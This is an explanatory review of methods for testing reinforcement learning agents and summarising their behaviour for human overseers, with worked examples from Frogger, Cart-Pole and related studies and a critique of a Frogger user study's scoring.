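| Starts near failure | Requires a search for dangerous states | Failures that begin elsewhere, and how often dangerous states occur |

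The 216 pairs in Frogger come from six pairs of directions, each with 36 combinations of values. One observation contains six of the 216 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen observations could include nearly all of them. But those observations might not include a frog with cars on three sides.

Covering every state is usually impossible, as with the 30 million states of the pendulum task. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) reports about 250,000 different states in only 2,111 runs of Cart-Pole, a similar simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole.

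Many states are also irrelevant, either because they can never occur or because the agent will fail in them whatever it does. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, leave the second kind out of their tests, because an unavoidable failure is not evidence about the agent's choices.

Grouping similar states makes coverage more manageable, but the groups can be too small or too large. Zolfagharian and colleagues put two states in the same group if, for every action, their Q-values fell in the same interval of width d. They then trained a model to predict whether a run would fail, given the groups its states belonged to. With d = 1, there were 1,035 groups and the model was right 97% of the time. With d = 0.005, there were 195,073 groups and its accuracy was 63%, slightly worse than always predicting success. With d = 100, there were only four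 groups and its accuracy was 77%.

Groups based on Q-values can also hide the agent's mistakes. If its network gives a safe position and a dangerous one the same values, both belong to the same group. The group then counts as covered once the agent has visited the safe position.

### Exploring the states evenly

One way to widen the records is to train a separate policy to explore. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, ignore the task's own reward and look for a policy whose visitation distribution has the highest possible entropy. Their algorithm builds a mixture of policies by repeating four steps:

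1. Run the mixture and estimate each state's share of the visits, d(s).
2. Give each state a reward of −ln d(s), apart from a constant, so that rare states earn more. A state with 50% of the visits earns 0.7 and one with 1% earns 4.6. Adding a small number to d(s) keeps the reward for unvisited states finite.
3. Train a new policy to collect as much of this reward as possible.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight.

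At the start of each run, the program draws one policy from the mixture and follows it to the end. Averaging the policies' action probabilities instead would be unreliable, because the resulting policy can visit states less evenly than the original policies do on average.

Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture's entropy comes within any chosen distance ε of the maximum. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the number of runs that guarantees this grows roughly as

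|S|²|A| / ε³ + |S|³ / ε⁶,

where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and the discount factor is fixed. Ten times as many states make the last term 1,000 times as large. This is an upper limit, and fewer runs may be enough in practice, but the experiments were small. They divided the states of a car into 90 cells and those of a pendulum into 64, and compared the mixture with random actions. For a simulated four-legged robot, they reduced 29 quantities to seven before measuring coverage. Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, avoids the repeated runs needed to estimate d(s), but tested the method only in deterministic grid worlds.

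The exploring policies show what can happen in the environment but not what the trained agent does, because the agent did not choose the actions. An overseer can find that out only by giving the agent control once an exploring policy has reached an unfamiliar state.

### Taking the agent off its usual path

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, a paper from a 2021 workshop, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) run an agent, pause it at a random moment and let an exploration policy choose the actions for a fixed number of steps. The agent then takes over again, and a video shows what it does. The videos are meant to prepare people for distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which an agent was trained or tested and those in which it is used.

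An experiment tested the idea on crowd workers, using a grid world of four connected rooms. In the main task, the agent usually succeeded from the room where it had trained and usually failed from another. Each participant watched ten videos of one type and then answered ten questions. Some participants picked the agent's real behaviour in an unfamiliar room from three options. Others predicted whether the agent would succeed from various rooms.

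| Videos | Picked the real behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Runs with the agent's firmest choices | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Runs after a detour | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

On the first task, participants scored significantly higher with the detour videos than with the others. But with about 100 answers, their 36% is not clearly better than the 33% expected from guessing. The very low scores for the other videos are more informative. One wrong option showed an agent that always succeeds, and participants who had watched only successful runs probably chose it. Ordinary videos therefore misled people about the new room, and the detour videos did better mostly because they avoided this. The differences on the second task were not significant.

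The exploration policy was also written by hand for this simple grid, so the study does not show how well a learned policy would work.

Frost and colleagues steer the agent to new states because placing it there directly could create situations that never occur. For example, a frog placed in the river with no log under it would drown whatever its policy. Steering with legal moves guarantees that the state is reachable in the simulator, although the agent might never get there by itself.

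Letting the agent reach states by itself shows how often it meets them. Runs that start from states it was steered to or placed in show only what it does there, so an overseer should keep the two sets of records apart. Suppose half the test runs start in a situation that makes up 1% of real use, and the agent fails 20% of the time there and 1% elsewhere. The tests show a failure rate of 10.5%, but the rate in real use is about 1.2%. Correcting the test result requires knowing how common each situation is in real use.

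Placing the agent can also change the estimated transition probabilities, because a frog placed beside a log at a random moment may meet a different mix of log speeds than one that hopped there.

### Searching for failures

Random runs seldom reveal rare failures, so researchers have developed ways to search for failures directly. Tappler and colleagues did this for the video game Super Mario Bros. Their program tries actions until the character dies, goes back to a state with an untried action, and continues until it completes the level. It also finds boundary states, in which survival is still possible but one action can make failure certain. A test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state, or slightly before or after it, and then gives the agent control.

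They can also test every sequence of k actions leading up to a boundary state. With four actions and k = 5, this takes 4⁵ = 1,024 tests per boundary state.

Because the result of an action can be random, the program repeats it. Observing a result of probability p at least once, with confidence c, takes

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

attempts, or 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 90%. Tappler and colleagues claim that this gives the same confidence of observing all possible states, which is too optimistic. If an action has ten equally likely results, 22 attempts produce all ten only about 30% of the time.

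Zolfagharian and colleagues search for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines recorded runs and keeps the most promising ones. In Cart-Pole, it found an average of 2,367 failures in 5,441 runs, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill, it found 466 in 2,948 runs, compared with 390. The Cart-Pole agent failed in about a third of the random runs, so this is weak evidence that the method would help with an agent that rarely fails. Altered runs can also be unrealistic or inconsistent, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out.

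Zolfagharian and colleagues derived readable rules from the failures. According to one rule, the agent fails if the cart gets close to the right edge with the pole leaning far to the right, without first passing through a state where it still had room to recover. The rules for Cart-Pole had a median precision of 98.75%, so almost all the runs they flagged were failures. But half the runs in the data were failures, and if only 1% had failed, the same error rates would give a precision of about 44%. The rules may also partly distinguish the sources of the runs, because the failures came from the genetic algorithm and the successes from random runs.

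In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five search methods with random testing. Random testing did well on simple tasks, but guided search mattered more on complex ones. To exclude impossible starts, they counted a failure only if a separately trained, reliable policy succeeded from the same start. This check is sensible, but it also discards starts where both policies fail and a better one could succeed.

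Kang and colleagues also found a trade-off between the number of failures a search finds and their variety. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives an example from Cart-Pole, where a search that concentrated on a few regions found many failures but missed those in another region, even with more tests.

Raw counts can be even more misleading if they include copies. In one experiment in *DreamTest* (2026), a genetic algorithm found an average of 36.8 failures of a simulated car, but 33.0 were exact replays. The other 3.8 covered only 1.1 groups of behaviour on average. DreamTest's own method, which ranks possible tests with a learned model of the environment, found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups.

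*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) clusters the traces of failed runs, then reports the number of groups and how evenly the failures are spread across them. It is better to try several numbers of groups, as *DreamTest* does with 2 to 40.

### Evolving informative starts

A search can also look for starts that are informative rather than dangerous. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, evolve a set of ten starting positions over 40 generations with a method called REACT. In each generation, the algorithm alters and recombines some of the starts, runs the agent from the new ones and keeps the ten with the highest scores. The score of a run is

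F = D_g + min √((D_l − D_l′)² + (C − C′)²),

where the minimum is over the other runs in the set, whose values have a prime. D_g is the distance from the path of the most similar other run, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. D_l is the share of all positions that the run visits, and C is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took.

Suppose a run has D_l = 0.10 and C = 0.90, and the closest other run on these two measures has 0.07 and 0.86. The second term is 0.05. If D_g is 0.27, the total score is 0.32. Runs that differ from the rest of the set score higher, whether the agent is hesitant or confident in them.

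Altmann and colleagues judge the sets by their "fidelity", the average gap between each run's reward and the mean reward, weighted by run length. Two equally long runs with rewards of 40 and 20 have a fidelity of 10, and two with rewards of 30 have a fidelity of 0. Despite its name, fidelity measures how much the rewards vary, not how accurately the runs represent the policy. The printed formula uses the mean of the absolute rewards, so two identical runs with a reward of −20 would score 40.

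They compared REACT with random starts and with a search that used fidelity as its score:

| Policy | REACT | Fidelity search | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 0.744 | 0.255 | 0.355 |
| Grid with holes | 2.130 | 0.291 | 1.486 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.842 | 0.336 | 0.106 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 training steps | 1.373 | 2.487 | 1.681 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 training steps | 0.137 | 0.249 | 0.173 |

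REACT did best on the first three policies but worst on the two better-trained robot arms. The final robot arm succeeded from almost everywhere, so its rewards hardly varied and no method could score highly on fidelity. REACT's runs with that arm still covered more of the space around it, which fidelity does not measure.

Altmann and colleagues also tested parts of the score separately. D_g alone did slightly better than the full score in the empty grid, slightly worse in the grid with holes, and better for the least trained robot arm. D_l alone and C alone both had near-zero fidelity in the two grids. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing runs whose paths are far apart.

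Their other measure, the optimality gap, compares the policy's rewards with those of the best possible policy. In the grid with holes, the gap was zero from the starting position used in training, so testing only from there would make the policy look flawless. Other starting positions exposed its weaknesses.

The empty grid has only 81 starting positions, so an overseer could run them all. A search is more useful for the robot arm, which has about 134 million possible starts in Altmann and colleagues' encoding. They did not test whether people understand an agent better after watching the selected runs.

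### How much is still missing?

Even with varied starting states, the overseer does not know how much remains unseen. Two estimates of this can help if the runs are independent, the policy stays the same, and the starting states come from the same distribution as in future use.

The first is Turing and Good's estimate of the chance that the next visit is to an unseen state. It equals the share of recorded visits that went to states seen exactly once. This works because, if we took one visit out of the records and treated it as the next one, its state would be new only if it occurred nowhere else in the records.

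An estimate based on states seen only once is too low if a frog spends two successive steps in a state that appears nowhere else, because that state then counts as seen twice. Counting whole runs is safer. The share of runs containing at least one state that appears in no other run estimates the chance that the next run will contain a new state.

Replays cause a similar problem. If the overseer copies every run, each state occurs at least twice and the estimate falls to zero. An overseer should remove copies made by replaying the same start with the same random numbers, but keep repeats that arise from independently drawn starts. For continuous states, the estimate is close to 100% and is useful only after similar states are grouped.

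The other estimate takes the 3/n rule of thumb for transitions and applies it to whole runs. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, because an agent with that failure rate would get through all 1,000 runs without failing only about 5% of the time. A 0.3% failure rate would still mean about 300 failures in 100,000 runs. The bound is also valid only if the test detects every failure.

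The same reasoning applies to unseen states. In their proof, Hazan and colleagues consider a policy that leaves the well-explored states in more than a fraction Δ of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all stay within those states is then at most e^(−nΔ), which is also about 5% for n = 1,000 and Δ = 0.3%.

Repeated or correlated runs weaken the bound. If the 1,000 runs are 100 runs replayed ten times each, the bound is 3%. If a driving agent instead completes 50 runs on each of 20 maps, and the map alone determines whether it fails, there are only 20 independent tests and the bound is about 14%. Starts chosen by a search do not give a valid bound, because they are not a random sample of future use.

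Choosing an agent because it passed the test also invalidates the bound. If a developer trains 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 0.3%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one completes 1,000 runs without failing. The overseer should therefore test the chosen version again on 1,000 new runs.

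## How are the measurements turned into something a person can read?

An overseer can't watch everything an agent does in simulation. The optimized Frogger agent's 2,000 test games contain about 576,000 steps, which would take about 38 hours to watch at the speed of the video clips Sequeira and Gervasio showed people. A behaviour summary is a small selection of moments or runs, and most of theirs last about 20 seconds. Such a summary leaves out nearly everything, so its usefulness depends on how the moments are chosen. The records can also be condensed into a graph or a set of rules, or described in words.

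### Moments in which the action matters

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) states the problem as choosing k clips of l consecutive states from the traces. The number of clips, k, represents the time and effort a person can put in. Each clip includes the states around the chosen moment, because a person can learn little about a self-driving car from a single second of driving.

Their algorithm scores each state's importance as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. Suppose a frog on a log faces a lilypad, and its four hops have Q-values of 5,000, 3,800, 3,800 and 2,500. The importance is 2,500. On an empty strip of grass, where the Q-values might be 3,000, 2,990, 2,990 and 2,980, it is only 20. The *IXDRL* toolkit later used the same gap to measure riskiness.

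Amir and Amir summarised agents playing a version of Pac-Man with five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games. While the games are running, the algorithm keeps the five most important moments so far and replaces the least important when it finds a more important one. Each clip contains the chosen state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it. To keep clips from overlapping, the algorithm then ignores the next 50 or so states.

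This pause can make the algorithm miss the most important states. If a state with an importance of 300 enters the summary at step 100, the algorithm will ignore one with an importance of 2,500 at step 120, and the clip won't show it either because it ends at step 110. Recording all the games first and choosing the states afterwards would avoid the problem. Amir and Amir note that their method can easily work this way, but they chose the online version because it needs less time and memory.

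The five most important moments may also be nearly identical. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces it if the new state is more important. Suppose a full summary contains a frog facing a lilypad, with an importance of 900, and a frog between two cars, with an importance of 100. If another lilypad moment scores 800, the basic algorithm replaces the moment between the cars with it. The variant compares the new moment with the first lilypad moment and leaves the summary unchanged, because 800 is less than 900.

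However, the most similar state in the summary may still be very different from the new one. A new kind of state with an importance of 800 is rejected if the most similar state in the summary scores 900, even if another state there scores only 100. Requiring a minimum similarity before comparing importance would fix this.

The choice of clips also depends on the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent may not recognise the states people consider important. If an agent had never learned that cars are dangerous, its Q-values on the road would differ little and the summary might not show the road. They also point out that the gap is less meaningful when there are many actions, because one of them may be terrible even if the agent would never consider it. The clips do not show how often such moments occur, which Amir and Amir think a summary should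 convey.

### Critical states

A critical state is one in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define it as a state in which acting at random would be much worse than acting optimally:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where the average is over all the actions and t is a threshold. If the four values are 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 0, this difference is 250. If they are 1,000, 0, 0 and 0, it is 750. HIGHLIGHTS gives both states an importance of 1,000, although the frog only has to avoid one bad hop in the former and has to find the one good hop in the latter. The definition by Huang and colleagues is better at identifying states that leave little room for error, but it can overlook a single disastrous action among many harmless ones.

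They also give a definition for agents without Q-values, in which a state is critical if the entropy of the policy's action probabilities is below a threshold. Ordinary training can produce a policy that almost always takes the same action in a given state, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ (rₜ + αHₜ),

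where Hₜ is the entropy of the action probabilities at step t and α determines how much it counts. The bonus encourages the agent to act randomly wherever the choice hardly affects the reward. Even so, Q-values were more reliable in practice, because a policy can raise its entropy in ways that make no difference. For example, it might vary the force on a joint beyond the limit at which the simulator caps it.

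Huang and colleagues want people to compare the policy's critical states with their own. A person may notice that the policy takes the wrong action in a critical state, treats a harmless state as critical, or omits a state the person considers critical. If a self-driving car's critical states do not include red lights, the person should refuse to use the car or be ready to take over at red lights.

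This last inference requires a complete set of critical states. In a summary of five clips, a red light may be missing because the policy does not treat it as critical, because five other moments scored higher, or because the simulation contained no red lights. An overseer worried about red lights should simulate one and look at the Q-values there.

### Other kinds of moments

Sequeira and Gervasio choose clips by their interestingness elements, preferring the most extreme examples of each kind. Some of their Frogger summaries contain four clips of one kind, such as frequent states or local minima. Others contain two clips from each of two opposite kinds, or one clip from each of six kinds: frequent and infrequent states, certain and uncertain executions, and local maxima and minima. Another type of summary shows one sequence of up to 80 steps from a minimum to a maximum.

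Each shorter clip lasts 21 steps, with ten before and ten after the chosen moment. It fades in and out because viewers could not always tell which part to notice. Sequeira and Gervasio also hid the level, score and remaining lives so that people had to judge the agents by their behaviour.

These summaries can include moments that have low importance. If cars surround a frog and every hop is equally deadly, the gap between the frog's Q-values is close to zero, so HIGHLIGHTS would leave the moment out. But the state's value is low and may well be a local minimum. These summaries can also include frequent states where the agent's choices make little difference.

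To avoid repetition, Sequeira and Gervasio use a different diversity rule. When a new moment would exceed the budget of k clips, they keep the k moments with the highest value of

(largest distance between any two moments) × (smallest distance between any two moments).

The distance between two moments must lie between 0 and 1. For Frogger, it was based on the difference in game score, so that the chosen moments show different stages of the game. The rule multiplies the largest distance in a set by the smallest. Three moments at 0, 0.2 and 0.9 have distances of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, so the product is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Moments at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 have a product of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The rule therefore ranks the second set higher, because it covers a slightly smaller range but has no two moments close together.

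The rule leaves out the distances between the smallest and the largest. Moments at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 have a product of 0.1, the same as moments at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, although the second set is better spread out. A single pair with the same score reduces the product to zero, however varied the other moments are. If an agent's score never changes, every set has a product of zero and the rule gives no way to choose between them. The distance should therefore measure something that varies in the records, such as the frog's position.

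### Ranking whole runs

A clip may not show how a decision affected the rest of the run. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole runs by the average of

(max Q − min Q) × R

over all their steps, where R is an additional factor. They tried several versions of R, including how firmly the agent chooses and how close it is to the goal according to its value function. They compared the versions on runs collected throughout training in two simulations, one with a two-link pendulum that has to swing upwards (Acrobot) and one with a spacecraft that has to land (LunarLander).

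| Five highest-ranked runs | Acrobot: mean steps | LunarLander: mean reward | LunarLander: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value gap alone | 70.0 | 117 | 1,000 |
| Gap × firmness of choice | 73.2 | 121 | 871 |
| Gap × closeness to goal | 68.8 | 207 | 319 |

In LunarLander, the runs chosen by the gap alone all lasted until the time limit, while those chosen by both the gap and closeness to the goal were much shorter and earned more reward. In Acrobot, the difference in length was barely more than one step.

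This is a weak test of the ranking, because the traces already contain the rewards and lengths. Sorting the runs by reward would find the best ones without any formula. The factor R is also questionable. Its most successful version divides the value of each state by the value of the final state and ignores the sign. In Acrobot, each step before the goal gives a reward of −1, so values are negative and rise towards zero as the agent nears the goal. If the final state has a value of −1, then R is 50 for a state with a value of −50 and only 2 for a state with a value of −2. R is therefore largest far from the goal.

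Clifford and colleagues then explain the chosen run by testing alternatives. At each state, they make the agent take a different action from the one it took, then let it follow its policy. For the run chosen using closeness to the goal, every alternative took longer in Acrobot and earned less in LunarLander. This suggests that the agent chose well in that run. It does not show that the agent usually chooses well, because a run selected for being exceptionally good will usually look better than its alternatives.

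Some alternatives to the runs chosen by the gap alone were better than the originals. Clifford and colleagues regard this as a failure of the selection, but such runs may be more useful to an overseer because they show where a different action would have helped. They also report that most runs of a fully trained agent are nearly equal in quality, which makes the ranking less useful, and suggest looking for critical states within a single run instead.

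### Graphs of the policy

A policy graph summarises all the runs at once. Like the graphs that Bauer and colleagues drew for robots, it shows how often the agent moves from one group of states to another. The groups need names before a person can read the graph. Sequeira and Gervasio describe this problem in work by Koul and colleagues, who converted neural networks with memory into diagrams of states and transitions. The diagrams revealed cycles in the agents' behaviour, but it was hard to tell what each state meant. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids this problem by labelling each group with the features used to form it. Its algorithm starts with a single group containing every state and repeatedly splits groups by the features that matter most. In Frogger, it might first separate states with water to the north from the rest, then split each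 group by whether a car is nearby.

Grouping states can make an agent look undecided even if it always takes the same action in any given state. Suppose a group called "car to the north" has 100 visits. In 60 of them, there is a free square to the east and the frog always hops east. In the other 40, it always hops south. The group's action probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.4, with an evenness of 0.49.

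The usual check is fidelity, the share of steps on which the simplified description gives the same action as the policy. Predicting the most common action in this group would be right 60% of the time. Splitting the group in two would raise this to 100%, but each split adds a node, and a graph with one node per state would have perfect fidelity but be impossible to read. Overseers should ask for the number of nodes as well as the fidelity. They should also ask for the fidelity of a trivial description, because if an agent hops north on 70% of its steps, "always hop north" already has a fidelity of 70%.

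A graph with high average fidelity can be wrong in rare situations. For example, if a car is about to hit the frog on 1% of steps, a graph that is wrong on all of those steps and right on the rest has a fidelity of 99%. The overseer should measure fidelity separately in critical states, and on runs not used to build the graph.

### Rules learned from traces

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) derives logical rules from traces. People first write a list of predicates, which are readable conditions such as "a vehicle is in the same lane". A program converts each recorded step into an example that lists the conditions that held, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take. Another program then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

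One of their experiments used two robots that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. In effect, one learned rule is that a robot carrying nothing should go forward if a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north. This is easy to read, but the predicates do not include the direction the robot faces. Unless "north" means straight ahead, the rule treats a robot facing the shelf the same as one facing away from it.

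Veronese and colleagues measure how well the rules match the agent with the activation rate. For each action, this is

(times the agent took the action and the rules gave it) / (times the agent took the action).

Unlike fidelity, the activation rate does not penalise rules that apply too often. Suppose an agent goes forward on 400 of 1,000 steps. If a rule gives "forward" on 300 of those steps and on 500 others, its activation rate is 75%, but it is right on only 300 of the 800 steps where it applies, or 37.5%. A rule that always gives "forward" would have an activation rate of 100%.

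In the warehouse, the activation rate of the whole set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Veronese and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations became more accurate, but even the final rate is low. They define it as the sum of the rates for the four actions, which would mean an average of about 7% per action. If the figure is actually an average, the rules still miss about 70% of the uses of a typical action. The rules may describe parts of the robots' behaviour, but an overseer could not rely on them to predict what a robot will do.

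The breakdown by action is more useful. At a simulated road intersection, the rules matched the agent's decisions to speed up or slow down better than its decisions to keep the same speed, probably because the agent kept its speed in many different situations.

Veronese and colleagues also compare sets of rules, for example from different stages of training. The syntactic distance between two sets is one minus the share of rule conditions they have in common. The semantic distance is one minus the share of actions they have in common when applied to the same situations. If one set says "brake if a car is within 10 metres" and the other says 11 metres, the syntactic distance for braking is 1, the largest possible, but the semantic distance is small. To find out whether retraining changed an agent's behaviour, an overseer should use the semantic distance, after checking that both sets of rules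 match their agents.

### Accounts in words

The simplest written explanations fill in a template. A program could use the records of the frog's hops towards a log to write, "In 200 attempts, the frog landed on the log 190 times and drowned 10 times." This sentence is as accurate as the counts, but someone has to decide in advance which sentences are worth including. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a system by Elizalde and colleagues that trains machine operators. When an operator makes a mistake, the system shows the best action, a justification suited to the operator's experience and a diagram of the most relevant variable. People had to supply the justifications from manuals or expert knowledge.

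Language models can write more flexible accounts, but they may add claims that the records do not support. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, try to prevent this by building a structured report before writing anything. They studied agents that are themselves built on language models and answer questions with tools such as web search, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Their method has four steps:

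1. A program converts the trace into a standard sequence of actions and observations, and a language model divides the user's goal into separate requirements.
2. At each step, the language model identifies which requirements the agent treats as settled and what evidence it has, with a reference to the trace for each claim.
3. Ordinary code discards claims without valid references and labels mismatches, such as when the agent treats a requirement as settled without evidence.
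4. A language model writes the account from this report and may refer only to what it contains.

To measure how faithful the generated reports were, a person independently wrote reference reports for 32 traces from 12 questions. The score is the share of the reference's requirement entries, counted step by step, that the generated report reproduces correctly. An entry counts as wrong if any part differs, including the evidence cited. The full method averaged 0.816, compared with 0.061 for a language model that filled in the same kind of report in a single attempt.

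The finished accounts differed less in faithfulness than the reports did. Human raters judged all the accounts from the full method to be at least partly faithful to the trace, compared with 87% of those based on single-attempt reports and 48% of those a language model wrote directly from the trace. Most of the benefit for faithfulness therefore seems to come from having a structured report at all. How the report was built mattered somewhat more for the overall ratings, which were positive for 97% of the accounts from the full method, 55% of those based on single-attempt reports and 22% of those written directly from the trace. Accounts based on single-attempt reports did worst on completeness, with 48% rated positively, against 70% of the direct accounts and 94% of those from the full method. The human sample was small, however.

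A language model was also a poor substitute for the human raters. It gave a positive overall rating to 83% of the accounts written directly from traces, a far higher share than people did, so an overseer should check a sample of the accounts against the traces rather than rely on automatic ratings.

For a reinforcement learning agent, ordinary code could calculate the visit counts, transition probabilities and values, and a language model would only have to put them into words. Each sentence could cite the games and steps it is based on. Vineis and colleagues stress that their method can explain only what the trace records, and the same limit would apply here. The traces of the fear-water agent's test games show that it never jumped onto a log in 2,000 games, but they don't show that it was afraid of the water, despite the name its designers gave it.

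## Do these explanations help people judge an agent correctly?

A program can check whether a summary matches the traces, but finding out whether the summary helps people requires a user study. Such studies are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

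Existing studies differ in whether they measure people's satisfaction with an explanation, their trust in the agent, their ability to predict what it will do, or whether they make the right decision about it. The last of these matters most for an overseer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot show whether it works. They want researchers to test what people can do with it, such as predicting the agent's next action or picking its goal from a list. They also recommend adding a condition without an explanation, because people may guess well without one.

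### How the Frogger study worked

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. They kept 77, excluding five who answered at most two of five quiz questions about the game correctly or finished in less than six minutes. The study compared 11 kinds of summary. Each participant saw six kinds, chosen at random, because watching all 11 would have taken too long. Each kind received between 36 and 50 sets of answers.

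For each kind, participants watched videos of the three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" and said that they were different each time, so participants believed they were watching people. They then answered these questions about each player:

- In which regions (river, middle grass strip, road or bottom grass strip) does it spend more time?
- In which regions does it need more practice?
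- Can it reach advanced levels (from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree)?
- Does it need help to get better (on the same scale)?

A final question asked how confident they were in their answers.

Sequeira and Gervasio scored the answers against each agent's 2,000 test games. The correct answers were the share of time the agent spent in each region, its deaths in each region, the mean level it reached and the mean number of lives it lost per game. They converted the answers and the game statistics into distributions and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, so lower scores are better. For the last two questions, each distribution is over the three agents, so the score measures how accurately participants compared them.

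| Clips shown | Time spent (mean of three agents, calculated) | Practice: optimized | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water | Who reaches high levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local maxima | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Local minima | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain executions | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain executions | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
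| Frequent states | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of every kind | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

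No kind of summary worked for every agent and every question. For example, clips of infrequent states gave the best result when people judged where the optimized agent needs practice, but the worst for the high-vision agent.

Clips of only good or only bad moments misled participants. Those who saw only local minima underrated the optimized agent and thought all three agents failed about equally. Clips of local maxima and certain executions let participants rank the agents fairly accurately, but misled them about how far the high-vision agent gets, probably because the clips left out its long delays on the road.

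The combination of frequent and infrequent states was the most consistent. It scored 0.06 on both comparisons between agents and had the lowest average over the questions about regions. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that a summary should show a variety of behaviour and that frequency is an especially useful way to select it. This is plausible, but with 11 kinds of summary and so many scores, one kind could do best partly by luck.

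Too much variety may also cause problems. Participants were least confident after watching one clip of every kind, and Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the mixture confused them. They also describe these participants' perceptions as poor overall, but the scores only partly support this. Participants who saw the mixture were bad at judging which agents reach high levels, but it was the second-best summary for showing where the agents spend their time.

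### What counted as a correct answer

The scores for frequent and infrequent states look contradictory. After seeing frequent states, participants compared the agents almost perfectly on reaching high levels (0.00) but badly on needing help (0.73). With infrequent states, the pattern reversed (0.92 and 0.03). This is probably due in part to how Sequeira and Gervasio converted average ratings into distributions. They used a softmax rule like the one that controlled the agents' exploration, but with the ratings in place of Q-values.

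This rule can turn a small difference in ratings into a very large difference in shares. With a temperature β of 0.05, average ratings of 3.6 and 3.4 for two agents would become shares of 98% and 2%. The study must have used a fairly low β, because with β = 1 the divergence from the levels reached could not exceed 0.82, even with the most extreme ratings. The divergence of 0.92 for infrequent states therefore probably means that participants rated the high-vision agent above the optimized one, but the difference in ratings may have been small.

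The question about practice has a more serious problem. The correct answer was supposed to be the region where the agent died most often, but the fear-water agent never died in the river during its test games because it never jumped in. Sequeira and Gervasio themselves say that this agent has the most difficulty jumping onto logs. A participant who agreed and named the river would have been marked wrong, and if everyone had named only the river, the divergence would have been close to 1.

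They report that participants thought the fear-water agent needed practice in all regions equally. But eight of the 11 scores are above 0.55, the highest divergence that an even split over four regions can have, however the deaths are distributed. In those eight cases, participants must have leaned towards a region where the agent seldom died. The divergence alone does not show which region it was. If it was the river, the summary with the worst score in the column, local minima at 0.80, revealed the fault most clearly.

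The count of deaths also excludes lives lost by running out of moves. These make up 70% of the high-vision agent's losses and 40% of the fear-water agent's, so the supposedly correct answer leaves out many of both agents' failures.

Sequeira and Gervasio used another measure, the Hellinger distance, to judge the ratings of each agent separately. They rescaled the ratings and the game results to the same range and treated each as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The distance H between two such curves is given by

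H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

The distance H is 0 if the curves are identical and approaches 1 as they separate. But the fear-water agent reached level 1 and lost three lives in every test game, so the standard deviation of its results is zero. This makes the square root in the formula for H zero, so H is 1 whatever the participants answered. The published distances for this agent are 0.99 in 21 of 22 cases and 0.98 in the other, so they don't measure how well people understood it.

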